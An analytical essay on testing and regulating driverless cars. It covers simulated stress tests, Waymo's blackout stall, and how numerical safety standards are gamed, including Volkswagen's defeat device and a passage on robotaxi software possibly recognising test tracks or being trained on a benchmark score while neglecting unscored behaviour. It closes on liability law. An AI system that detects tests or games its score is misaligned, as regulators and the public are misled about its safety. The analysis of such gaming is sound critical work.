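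The Behavioral Competency Test resembles a driving test with 14 tasks, such as responding to a car that cuts in. For most tasks, the researchers calculated how hard the car would have to brake, accelerate or swerve to avoid a collision, and compared this with recordings of human drivers. They excluded cases that needed almost no response and cases that demanded more than human drivers can do or the grip of a dry road allows; for braking, the limit was 7.06 m/s². They ran each of the remaining 783 cases three times. A car that collided even once failed that task, and failing any task meant failing the whole test.

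In simulation, Autoware passed six tasks and failed eight. It hit pedestrians who crossed outside a crosswalk in 79 percent of runs, but crashed in only 7 of 273 runs when turning left across traffic. Both tasks count equally as failures under the pass rule. The rule also doesn't cover excessive caution, which the researchers reported separately. Autoware passed the cut-in task although it overreacted in 81 percent of cases, and on a real road the car behind might have hit it.

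Passing is supposed to show competence with 95 percent confidence. But the calculation assumes that a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones, and the hidden collision beside the van shows how that assumption can fail.

The Driving Intelligence Test estimates how often the car crashes in ordinary traffic. The researchers ran about 3,500 laps of a simulated town in which other drivers sometimes made hostile moves, and used importance sampling to correct for the added danger. Autoware's estimated crash rate was about one every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times that of human drivers. The test also exposed a bug that left the car stuck in a small roundabout when another vehicle edged in at a particular position. Autoware's developers fixed the bug after the researchers reported it.

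The result does not cover Autoware's perception, because the researchers gave it the exact positions of nearby objects. They also note that human drivers crash in their simulation at nearly the same rate as in Michigan. This is weaker evidence of the simulation's accuracy than it seems, because they had adjusted the simulated drivers' mistakes to match crash statistics. A twofold error hardly matters when a car is 1,000 times worse than human drivers, but it could decide the result for a car that drives about as well as a human.

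On a test track, a Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving faced a dummy car turning left across its path and a dummy child crossing the road. The Tesla passed all ten cases. The result is encouraging, but a car that failed a quarter of such cases would still pass ten in a row about one time in 18. Liu and colleagues present the track tests as a demonstration of the method.

### A failure without a frequency

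The van search shows that the car will hit a pedestrian who crosses right beside the van if she leaves the curb within a particular half-second. The search can't show how often that happens, because the table would be the same however often people stepped out there. Suppose someone steps out there in the ten seconds before a car arrives once in every 1,000 hours of driving, and every moment in those ten seconds is equally likely. The car would then hit someone once in 20,000 hours. If people stepped out there only once in 100,000 hours, it would hit someone once in two million hours.

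Adaptive stress testing ranks failures by likelihood, but the ranking depends on assumptions about how people move. Koren and colleagues assumed that pedestrians keep to their course on average, but acknowledge that real behaviour may depend on where the vehicle is and how attentive the pedestrian is. Such searches also tend to settle on one failure and miss others, as *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) points out. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) develops a method that finds failures while estimating their probability. The method still needs realistic figures for how often each condition occurs.

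Not knowing how often a hazard occurs matters less when the precaution imposes little burden. If slowing down beside parked vans adds a few seconds to a trip, a developer can justify it under the Hand formula with only a rough estimate of the probability of harm. An extra lidar on every car is harder to justify with such a rough estimate.

### Crashes that no driver could avoid

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, ran a search with two cars and two pedestrians at a crosswalk. It returned 25 failures. In every one, a pedestrian had walked up to a car that had already stopped, so no change to the car's software would have helped.

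They then rewarded the algorithm for finding failures unlike its earlier ones. In four of the next 25, the first car braked too little for a pedestrian, and in six, the second car came too close to the first. Pedestrians still caused the other 15. In a separate experiment, they counted a collision only if the car had broken the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. This produced more useful failures, including one in which sensor errors kept the car from stopping at all for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it.

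This kind of filter needs a reference for what the car should have done, and the choice of reference can cause the filter to miss a mistake by the car. As Corso and colleagues applied the rules, a response could be improper only once a collision was imminent, so approaching too fast did not count as improper.

The Michigan competency test has a similar gap, because it calculates the required braking from the car's own normal speed. Autoware approached the crossing pedestrian at 5 m/s and the Tesla at 8.9 m/s. To stop for a child who appears 3 meters ahead, a car would have to brake at 4.2 m/s² from Autoware's speed and at 13.3 m/s² from the Tesla's, ignoring reaction time. The test would therefore count this case against Autoware but exclude it as impossible for the Tesla. It would be fairer if it used a careful driver's speed to set the limit for both cars.

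The van search needs a reference too. The European rule requires a car to lose at least 20 km/h before hitting someone who steps out from behind an obstacle. Under that rule, the impacts at 16 and 12 mph would fail and those at 7 and 3 mph would pass. A regulator who wanted no impacts at all would have to make the car pass the van at 5.6 mph or less, so that it could always stop before someone stepping out right beside the van reached the car's path, but few careful drivers go that slowly past every parked van.

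### When a whole fleet stops

As Waymo expands, its cars keep encountering situations they aren't prepared for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Most of these situations affect one car, but some affect a whole fleet at once.

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, then wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that the procedure had worked in smaller outages. This time, a surge of requests created a backlog. Fortune (2025) described videos of some cars stopped in the middle of intersections while other drivers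 swerved around them.

In a filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) said that requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 p.m. and that it suspended the service about an hour later. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some because of ordinary traffic. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, writes of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to confuse stops with cars. It also reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. One ambulance was delayed for 40 minutes, and Waymo cars blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation. A 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*.

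A procedure that is safe for one car can fail for a fleet. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 800 cars each normally ask for help once every two hours, or 400 requests an hour in total, and the staff can answer 600. In a power cut, each car asks every half hour. The cars now make up to 1,600 requests an hour, and after 30 minutes more than 300 of them are waiting in the road. A test with one car at one dark junction would not show this. Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how many remote workers it has per car, so outsiders cannot do the calculation with real figures.

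A court would probably find the hazard foreseeable. A hazard analysis that covered late responses from remote workers would readily reveal it, and the European regulation had required manufacturers to test for failures of remote support since 2022. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. It could also run drills with simulated outages and keep more staff on call, though they would have little to do on most days.

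Other fleet-wide failures have had different causes. On March 31, 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on the streets of Wuhan, which police blamed on a "system failure" (Reuters, 2026). Some passengers were trapped for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). On July 4, Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco (Popa, 2026). Holiday traffic on July 4 is an easily foreseeable hazard.

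Failures like these also violate the rule of three's assumption that a fleet's accidents happen independently. Ten million miles driven on ordinary days are weak evidence of how the same cars will behave in a blackout.

### The cost of knowing

In a negligence claim, a court asks what the defendant knew or ought to have known about the danger. Suppose a developer's search finds the 16-mph impact beside the van, the developer changes nothing, and a year later one of its cars hits someone in the same way. The victim's lawyer would not have to argue that a reasonable developer would have thought of the hazard, because this developer had found it. In many American states, a jury can also award punitive damages if a company consciously disregarded a known danger.

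This can make it cheaper for a company not to look for hazards. Suppose a crash would cost the company $5 million if it did not know of the hazard and $50 million if it knew and did nothing, and a fix costs $20 million. If the company expects one crash, it saves $15 million by not knowing. If it expects five, not knowing costs $25 million, so finding and fixing the hazard is cheaper. The incentive not to look is therefore strongest for rare hazards, which road testing is least likely to reveal.

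A manufacturer cannot rely entirely on ignorance as a defence, because American courts generally expect it to know what an expert in its field would know, including what reasonable testing would have revealed. As searching for hazards becomes cheaper, reasonable testing would reveal more of them. The Michigan crash-rate test took about 936 hours on rented servers, which a robotaxi company can easily afford. But a victim would need experts to show that a reasonable search would have found the particular failure, whereas a test report in the company's files would prove that the company knew about it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation has asked for legal protection for such documents, but that does not show that any carmaker has searched less.

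### Getting developers to search

A regulator could require a minimum search for hazards, specifying the methods, the range of conditions and the number of runs. Companies could then no longer save money by not looking for hazards within that range. But some would do only the minimum, so the regulator would have to keep extending it.

Outside testers could search for failures instead, as the Michigan researchers did. They have no reason to avoid finding one, and they can publish what they find. But they need access to the software or the car, and track tests are slow. The Tesla track tests covered ten cases, while the Autoware simulations covered 783.

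Lawmakers could also keep test results out of court. Companies would then search more freely for faults and write franker reports, but injured people would lose some of their best evidence. A company could also find a deadly fault, do nothing and keep the proof secret.

A narrower version would protect a finding only if the company promptly reported it to the regulator and then either fixed the problem or justified leaving it by a set date. Similarly, the US Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for a pilot's accidental violation if the pilot promptly reports it to a program that NASA runs. For driverless cars, the regulator would need enough engineers to judge the justifications, since a search may find thousands of failures and no company can fix them all. The narrower version seems the best of the four remedies, because a company that found the collision beside the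 van and ignored it would lose its protection.

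## How numerical standards are gamed or misapplied

A company games a safety standard when it raises its score without making its vehicles safer. For example, if NHTSA required a robotaxi to stop for a school bus in twenty runs out of twenty, a company could pass by tuning its software to the bus and speed used in the test, which would not protect children getting off other buses. Even a result that nobody has gamed can be misapplied, as when an official treats an honest pass on a dry track as evidence of how the car will perform on icy roads.

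### Goodhart's law

Gaming a numerical standard is an instance of Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, lists four ways this can happen, and each has a counterpart in driving.

A developer can appear to meet a crash-rate standard through luck. Suppose it tests twenty equally safe versions of its software, each over a distance in which it should have ten crashes on average. There is a three in four chance that the best of the twenty will have five or fewer. If the developer releases that version, it can report half the true crash rate or less without cheating.

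A measure that tracks safety within a normal range can also stop doing so when a developer pushes it to an extreme. Drivers who leave longer gaps probably have fewer crashes, but if a robotaxi left 100 meters in city traffic, other cars would keep cutting in front of it. A measure may also record only a symptom of unsafe driving. Hard braking often means that a driver saw a hazard late, so a developer who limits how hard the car can brake, without helping it detect hazards sooner, will record fewer hard stops and more collisions. Finally, a company whose aims differ from the regulator's may study the measure to find ways to exploit it.

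*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which optimizing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The paper proves that the outcome depends on how often the measure is very badly wrong. Road safety looks like a bad case, since a car can score well on thousands of ordinary trips and still cause a death by failing to recognize a rare object.

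### Recognizing the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-known example of deliberate gaming. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company sold about 590,000 of them from model years 2009 to 2016 with software that turned the emission controls fully on only during emissions tests. In normal driving, some of them emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

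Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the agency's list of the signals the software used to recognize a test: steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had been running and air pressure. These were enough because the test followed a published speed pattern on laboratory rollers, where nobody needs to steer.

No case like Volkswagen's is publicly known in automated driving, but a robotaxi's software could tell a test track from a street far more easily than Volkswagen's could detect a laboratory, because a robotaxi has cameras, satellite positioning and detailed maps. Developers could also inflate test scores by accident. Software trained on recordings of track tests may become very good at detecting foam dummies, and its score would then overstate how well it detects children.

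### Designing to the tested case

A company can also pass a test honestly and neglect whatever the test leaves out. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety introduced a crash test in which only the outer quarter of a car's front hits a barrier, as if the car had clipped a tree. The institute tested the driver's side because a car always has a driver but not always a passenger. Thirteen manufacturers changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of them then earned a good rating.

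IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) describes 40 mph passenger-side crash tests of seven small SUVs that all had good driver-side ratings. Only one would have earned a good rating on the passenger side. Three would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one poor. In the worst performer, a 2015 Toyota RAV4, the barrier pushed up to 13 inches further into the cabin than on the driver's side, and the door opened. *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses* (Mueller and Nolan, 2016) identifies this kind of intrusion as the main reason for the lower ratings.

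The engineers also ran an older test, which uses 40 percent of the car's width, on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and one other SUV, and both did well. Carmakers sell many of these models in countries where the driver sits on the right, and those countries run the older test on that side. Only the institute ran the newer test. The weakness therefore appeared where nobody was testing, which makes it hard to explain by chance or by the bracing around the steering wheel and pedals.

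The institute had encouraged carmakers to strengthen the driver's side first if that meant improving more models quickly, so doing this was not cheating, and drivers did benefit. But a buyer who saw the good rating would have had no reason to expect less protection in the front passenger seat.

### Training software on its own score

Developers increasingly train driving software to maximize a benchmark score, and this training can unintentionally neglect behaviour that the score leaves out. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores four-second driving plans from 0 to 1 on avoiding collisions, staying on the road, making progress and similar qualities. The original version records whether the car is driving in the right direction but gives this no weight in the total score.

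The researchers took plans that followed the route and shifted them sideways into oncoming lanes, keeping the qualities that the score measures nearly equal. Across 42 pairs of plans, the shifted cars drove an average of 8.8 meters against traffic, but the average score changed by about 0.00002.

Training on the score also made some programs worse at keeping to the correct direction. The smaller version of one program, ReCogDrive, improved from 0.863 to 0.905 overall, but its direction score fell from 0.980 to 0.967. Another, NoRD, improved on both measures, from 0.738 to 0.846 overall and from 0.946 to 0.963 on direction, though it started from lower scores. Leaving a behaviour out of the score allows it to deteriorate but does not guarantee that it will. These are research programs in simulation, and there is no comparable public evidence about commercial robotaxi software.

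### Choosing which crashes count

A company can also improve its figures by choosing what to count, and it may be most tempted to leave out crashes blamed on the other driver. Goodall (2021), in *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates*, reports that in 73 percent of California crashes involving automated cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle struck the automated car from behind. Excluding these crashes could cut a company's reported crash rate by almost three-quarters, even if needless braking by its own cars had caused many of them.

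There is no documented case of a company passing a release requirement this way, partly because regulators have hardly begun to make release depend on crash counts. The closest evidence comes from Tesla's safety reports on Autopilot, a driver-assistance feature that needs constant human supervision. *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* (Goodall, 2024) compared the reports before and after Tesla revised them in January 2023.

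Tesla originally divided its crashes into three groups: with Autopilot on, with only active safety features such as automatic emergency braking, and with neither. It later merged the last two groups, including for past quarters. In the old figures for mid-2018 to early 2021, Autopilot averaged 43 percent fewer crashes per mile than active safety features alone. In the revised figures, it had 62 percent fewer than all other driving, although Autopilot's own crash rate had barely changed.

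The merged rate should have fallen between the two old ones, but in eight of the eleven quarters it was higher than both. It should also have been close to the rate with safety features on, because automatic braking turns on at the start of every drive. Tesla said it had removed duplicates and events in which no airbag or similar restraint deployed. Goodall suggests the new figures may also leave out some driving with the safety features on, but could not confirm this and does not accuse Tesla of doing it on purpose. The comparison was possible only because earlier research and the Internet Archive had preserved the old figures.

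### Choosing the human benchmark

Even an accurate crash rate can make an autonomous system look safer or more dangerous than human drivers, depending on which roads, cars and drivers it is compared with. Koopman and Widen point out that the most dangerous type of road in Pennsylvania has about five times as many deaths per mile as the safest, the Pennsylvania Turnpike. The average American car is also about 12 years old and lacks newer safety equipment, and some of the people driving such cars are drunk or otherwise impaired.

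Suppose a new fleet has 0.8 deaths per 100 million miles, and ordinary traffic has 1.2. Suppose also that drunk drivers cause 30 percent of deaths while driving very few of the miles, that automatic braking would prevent 20 percent of the remaining deaths, and that the fleet uses only roads with half the average death rate. Each row of the table corrects for one more of these factors.

| Human benchmark | Deaths per 100 million miles | The fleet's rate is |
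|---|---|---|
| All drivers | 1.20 | 33% lower |
| Sober drivers | 0.84 | 5% lower |
| Sober drivers in cars with automatic braking | 0.67 | 19% higher |
| The same drivers on the fleet's own roads | 0.34 | 138% higher |

Almost any comparison should include the correction for roads. Whether the human benchmark should include drunk drivers depends on its purpose. An estimate of how many lives the fleet will save should include them, because some of its passengers would otherwise have driven home drunk, but a test of whether the fleet drives with reasonable care should leave them out. It is a mistake to use one benchmark to support a claim that requires the other, and a company that picks its benchmark after seeing the results is gaming the number.

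A very large safety margin would make the smaller corrections unimportant. Koopman and Widen mention a factor of ten or more, but note that this may require far more of the software than is needed to show that it is safer than people.

### Better brakes and a worse driver

Correcting for automatic braking also reveals the risk subsidy that Koopman and Widen describe. Suppose people have 100 crashes over some distance in ordinary cars, and the same people would have 70 in new cars with automatic braking. If the computer has 90 crashes driving those new cars, the company can truthfully advertise 10 percent fewer crashes than ordinary traffic, even though the computer crashes 29 percent more often than people would in the same cars.

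Most of Autopilot's 43 percent advantage in Tesla's old figures came from where people used it, which was almost entirely on freeways. After adjusting for road type, Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, estimated the improvement at only 10 percent. With further adjustment, it became the 11 percent increase in crashes that Koopman and Widen cite. Because the adjustments change the direction of the effect, and both results depend on Tesla's own counts, they do not settle whether Autopilot made driving safer or more dangerous.

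Carmakers can sell better brakes without the computer driver, so even a regulator interested only in total harm has reason not to credit the software with crashes the brakes prevent. If people driving the new cars would have had only 70 crashes and the computer driver has 90, letting the computer drive adds 20 crashes. The fair comparison is with a careful person driving the same model, though few people may drive that model on the same streets.

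### Limits carried to new conditions

A requirement that works in one set of conditions may fail in another. A company that limits its robotaxi to 10 mph beside cars outside a school assumes a dry road, where the car can stop in about 2.8 meters. On packed snow, where it can brake at only about 2 m/s², it would need 6.3 meters. It would need almost the same distance on a dry road at 17 mph, the speed at which Waymo's car approached the queue in Santa Monica, so a car that obeyed the limit on snow would lose all of the protection the limit was meant to provide.

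Drone limits based on how many people are below can fail in the same way, because a festival can briefly fill a field with as many people as live in a town.

Benchmark scores can be just as sensitive to how a simulator works. Zhu and colleagues tested a program called Qwen-Drive on 288 difficult scenes using two simulation methods. When a simulated controller steered a model car along each plan, training on a score reduced the number of times the car left the road from 66 to 27. When the simulator moved the car exactly as planned, the same training raised it from 26 to 111. A developer who used only the first method would have reported a large safety improvement.

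A human operator of a conventional machine can notice that conditions have changed. Koopman and Widen argue that an automated vehicle has to do this itself, by refusing trips outside its operational design domain and responding safely if conditions change on the way. People who use its safety record also need to account for changes in conditions. Waymo's earlier human benchmarks covered only surface streets, so the company's Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025) calculated separate ones for freeways from crash and mileage data in four states. The freeway benchmarks correct the comparison of crash rates, but they would not have shown that the cars might drive into closed construction zones.

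### Risk moved from one group to another

An ordinary design choice can cause the kind of risk transfer that Koopman and Widen warn about. Suppose engineers make a car's software wait for more certainty before it brakes. The car will make fewer false stops, so other cars will run into it less often, but it will brake later for pedestrians. If the first effect is larger, the fleet's total injuries fall even though more pedestrians are hurt. Koopman and Widen quote Goodall's example of a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians, which may be unacceptable although it saves 900 lives overall. They also cite a 2020 European Commission ethics report that would allow no increase in risk for any category of road user.

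No robotaxi fleet has clearly produced such a transfer of risk, though the IIHS study of Waymo had too few crashes to detect one. Human drivers in that study had about one crash with a cyclist per 20 million miles, so a company would need nearly 200 million miles to have a good chance of detecting that its cars had doubled that rate. By then, the cars would have had about ten more crashes with cyclists than human drivers would have over the same distance.

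Risk can also be concentrated in one neighborhood. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents involving robotaxis, 11 of them around the Tenderloin, a small and poor district. Koopman and Widen find this concerning but note that the district has unusually many emergency calls, which probably explains part of the cluster. Many such incidents involve a car blocking firefighters without hitting anyone, so a crash rate would not include them.

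### A hollow safety case

Supporters of numerical limits can reply that companies game qualitative standards too. On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel reached a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems, whose predecessors had built the aircraft, and a Ministry of Defence team had finished the Nimrod's safety case the year before. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss.

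According to the inquiry's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40 percent of the hazards in the Nimrod's safety case "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified", and deliberately did not tell the ministry how many there were. The hazard that destroyed the aircraft was among them. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports. Most of those involved assumed that an aircraft that had flown successfully for 30 years must be safe, so the safety case became a "tickbox" exercise. A robotaxi company whose vehicles have driven a hundred million miles could easily make the same mistake.

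A simple count of open hazards would have exposed the problem when BAE handed over its work, but people could have gamed that count too. The ministry's team later reviewed the outstanding hazards and classed the fatal one as "Tolerable", which would have lowered the count even though the pipe was still just as hot.

Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, still calls safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He would rename them "risk cases", so that the people writing them look for dangers instead of setting out to prove the system is safe. He would also involve the people who operate and maintain the equipment. At the Nimrods' home base, very few of them had known the safety case existed.

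### What the remedies leave open

One remedy is to keep part of the test secret. A week after the Volkswagen case became public, EPA (2015) told manufacturers that it might add tests under any conditions a vehicle could reasonably meet in normal use, but did not specify which conditions. Daly and Krisher (2015) reported that the new tests would include driving on the road. This matters because software could still have detected an unannounced test on the same rollers from the motionless steering wheel.

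*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), a paper on transparency in AI, accepts that publishing a measure can make it easier to game, but argues that outsiders cannot properly understand a system without knowing what it aims for. A regulator could avoid most of the problem with complete secrecy by publishing the measure, the pass mark and the range of conditions, then drawing the individual cases at random. If a car fails in a fifth of the range, twenty random cases have a 99 percent chance of including a failure. If it fails in only 1 percent of the range, they will miss the problem about four times in five. Two identical cars could also get different results, which is hard to reconcile with the American demand that a manufacturer know for certain whether its vehicle passes.

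Using several measures makes it harder to improve one at the expense of another. When Zhu and colleagues rescored driving plans with a newer version of the benchmark that includes direction and lane keeping, the advantage of one trained program over its predecessor shrank from 0.029 to 0.003, too small to distinguish from zero. But if the measures are added into a single score, a gain on one can still offset a loss on another. Requiring a car to pass each measure separately prevents this, but it also fails more good cars. If ten independent tests each wrongly fail a good car 5 percent of the time, about 40 percent of good cars will fail at least one.

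A list of measures also can't cover a weakness that nobody has thought of. Once testers find one, adding a test for it can bring quick improvement. IIHS began testing the passenger's side in 2017, and Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test* reports that five of seven small SUVs earned good ratings in a later round. They may not have been the same models as before, but the improvement is what one would expect if carmakers had responded to the new test.

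Independent data may be the most valuable remedy, because outsiders caught Volkswagen. *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, a statement from California's air regulator, CARB, credits an analysis by West Virginia University and the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group. Outsiders who study automated cars have less data. As Goodall pointed out in the note on Tesla, NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes but not miles driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate unless the company publishes its mileage. Regulators could require companies to report mileage by type of road and, if they change definitions, to publish results under the old ones too. Researchers would still depend on the companies to record events correctly.

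In-service monitoring is the hardest of these remedies to game, since a company cannot easily hide injuries to pedestrians. Monitoring can show that a car which passed its tests is failing on real streets, but only after people have faced the risk, and rare failures may take years to appear. Someone also has to act on the warning. In November 2004, 22 months before the fatal fire, a duct in the same hot-air system ruptured on another Nimrod, and the inquiry thought this should have served as a warning.

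## What compliance with a number proves in court

Suppose a robotaxi company passes every test honestly. Its fleet causes one death per 600 million miles, half the rate the European figure allows at 30 mph. Its cars also meet the European requirement to slow by at least 20 km/h before hitting a pedestrian who steps out from behind an obstacle. Suppose also that both requirements are law where the company operates.

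One evening, one of the company's cars passes a parked van at the 25-mph limit, and a 70-year-old man steps out from behind the van. The car brakes to 12 mph but knocks him down, and he dies of a head injury. His widow sues. Her best argument is that the car was going too fast. At 20 mph, with the same braking, it would have stopped before reaching him, and slowing down beside parked vans adds only a few seconds to a trip. The company replies that it met every requirement. That compliance could have any of four legal effects.

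| Effect of compliance | What the widow has to do | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Ends the claim | She loses, however good her argument about speed | A few US federal standards |
| Creates a presumption that the car was safe | Show that the requirement was inadequate or that the company misled the regulator | Texas, for mandatory federal standards |
| Serves as evidence | Persuade the jury that 25 mph was too fast anyway | Most American states |
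| Counts for nothing | Show that the car caused the accident | Claims against the car's insurer in Britain |

### Breaking a rule and obeying one

In American courts, breaking a safety law hurts a defendant much more than obeying one helps. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, breaking a safety law without an excuse counts as a breach of the duty of care. New York's highest court applied this doctrine in *Martin v. Herzog* (1920) to a man who died while driving a buggy at night without the lights the law required. The doctrine applies only if the law was meant to prevent the kind of accident that occurred, and the party alleging negligence must still prove that the violation caused the harm.

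Product liability law also gives more weight to violation than to compliance. Section 4 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of American law, treats a product that breaks a safety regulation as defective with respect to the risks the regulation was meant to reduce. A jury should consider compliance, but it can still find a compliant product defective. The usual reason is that regulators write minimum requirements and cannot foresee every danger. Compliance also does not rebut the claim that the car drove worse than a careful human would have, which Sartor and colleagues treat as a separate ground for liability.

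If the car in the example had slowed by only 6 mph, the widow could have proved a breach by pointing to the rule. A limit on the whole fleet's death rate would help her much less. Suppose the fleet had caused one death per 200 million miles when the limit was one per 300 million. Staying within the limit would have prevented a third of the deaths, but she would have to show that her husband's was probably one of them. The odds would favor her only if the fleet were more than twice as dangerous as the limit allowed. She could argue instead that the car should not have been on the road at all. Courts have usually rejected the same argument about unlicensed drivers, because the lack of a license does not show that someone drove badly.

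Some states give compliance more weight. Under a Texas statute, a manufacturer is presumed not liable if its design meets a mandatory federal standard for the risk in question. The widow could rebut that presumption by showing that the standard did not adequately protect the public. She would have a fair case, since the 20 km/h rule gives a manufacturer no reason to make its cars approach slowly.

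### Doing what everyone else does

Many of the numbers in this field come from industry bodies and are not law. Following them is evidence of care, but it is not conclusive. Judge Learned Hand explained why in *The T.J. Hooper* (2d Cir. 1932), a case about two tugs that lost their coal barges in a storm off the New Jersey coast in 1928. The tugs had no working radios, so they missed weather reports that had sent other tugs to shelter. Although few tug owners supplied radios at the time, Hand held the tugs unseaworthy. He reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device, and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

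The new UN rules on automated driving will probably reach American juries as evidence of this kind. According to Sidley, the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own regulations, but manufacturers may adopt it as a recognized benchmark. A company that ignored it would then have to explain why. Even a company that followed it could lose if the whole industry had neglected a cheap precaution.

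### When a federal standard ends the claim

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law, including the tort law the widow relies on. Under the federal vehicle-safety statute, complying with a standard does not exempt anyone from common-law liability, but the Supreme Court has held that some standards still pre-empt tort claims.

In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a woman who had driven her 1987 Accord into a tree argued that Honda should have fitted an airbag. Federal rules required automatic restraints in only a tenth of that year's cars and let manufacturers choose between airbags and other types. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the government had deliberately sought a gradual introduction and a mix of devices. A state-law duty to fit airbags would have obstructed that plan, so the claim failed.

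*Williamson v. Mazda* (2011) had the opposite result. A passenger died in a minivan seat that had only a lap belt, which federal rules allowed as an alternative to a lap-and-shoulder belt. Regulators had left the choice open mainly because they doubted that the better belt was worth its cost in that seat. The court held that this doubt about cost did not block the claim.

The widow's case would therefore depend on why the regulator chose the number. If NHTSA had explained that cars slowing down beside every parked van would cause rear-end collisions, and had set the 20 km/h rule to balance the two dangers, the company could rely on *Geier*. If NHTSA had rejected a stricter rule only because of its cost, she could probably sue under *Williamson*. Driverless-car companies can seldom use either argument about how their cars drive, because as of March there was no federal regulation of automated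 driving systems.

The SELF DRIVE Act is the leading federal bill on driverless cars. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026), the bill's February 8 text, would require a safety case for each version of a driving system and stop states from banning a system that has one. Complying with the safety-case and crash-reporting duties "does not exempt a person from liability at common law", so a widow could still sue a company that had complied.

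In a January letter, the National Association of Consumer Advocates (2026) and other groups warned that an "extremely ambiguous" savings clause threatened negligence and product liability claims. The clause in the February text is fairly clear, but the older statute had a similar one, and that clause did not save Geier's claim. A company could argue that a verdict against its basic design amounts to a state ban. This argument looks weak when the verdict orders only damages, but a court could accept it.

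Another objection in the letter was that states could no longer require companies to hand over crash video. The February text would still bar states from requiring crash reports. Those reports would instead go to a federal database that protects confidential business information. That could make it harder for a victim to find out, before suing, what happened in the crash.

The bill has not become law. FastDemocracy's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) records a 12–11 subcommittee vote on February 10 as its last action. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) reported in June that the full committee had not reached bipartisan agreement.

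### The European directive and the British insurer

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It explicitly covers software, and an injured person does not have to prove that the company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

The claimant normally has to prove the defect, but a court must presume one if the product does not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. It must also presume one if the manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence after a court order. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption. The first would probably apply to a car that slowed by only 10 km/h, but probably not to a fleet that exceeded the EU's 10<sup>-7</sup> deaths per hour, because that figure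 is only a suggestion in the regulation.

The directive gives manufacturers no matching presumption for meeting every requirement. Compliance is one of the circumstances a court considers. It is a complete defence only if the legal requirement caused the defect, and the 20 km/h rule did not require the company to pass the van at 25 mph. A manufacturer can generally also avoid liability if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, but a simple search of speeds and distances would have revealed this one.

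In Britain, the widow could claim from the vehicle's insurer instead of suing the manufacturer. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays the victim when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. She would not have to prove carelessness or a defect, though a court could reduce the payment if her husband had stepped out carelessly. The insurer could then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

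Compliance matters again in that second dispute. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), a case about a broken hip implant, the High Court gave regulatory compliance considerable weight but did not make it a complete defence. Under the British arrangement, the two companies argue about what compliance proves after the widow has been paid, though the arrangement doesn't settle that question.

### Putting a price on a life

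A company that sets an acceptance criterion has to write down how many deaths it will accept. If the criterion is one death per 300 million miles, a fleet that drives three billion miles a year can have ten deaths a year and still meet it, and a plaintiff's lawyer would show that figure to a jury.

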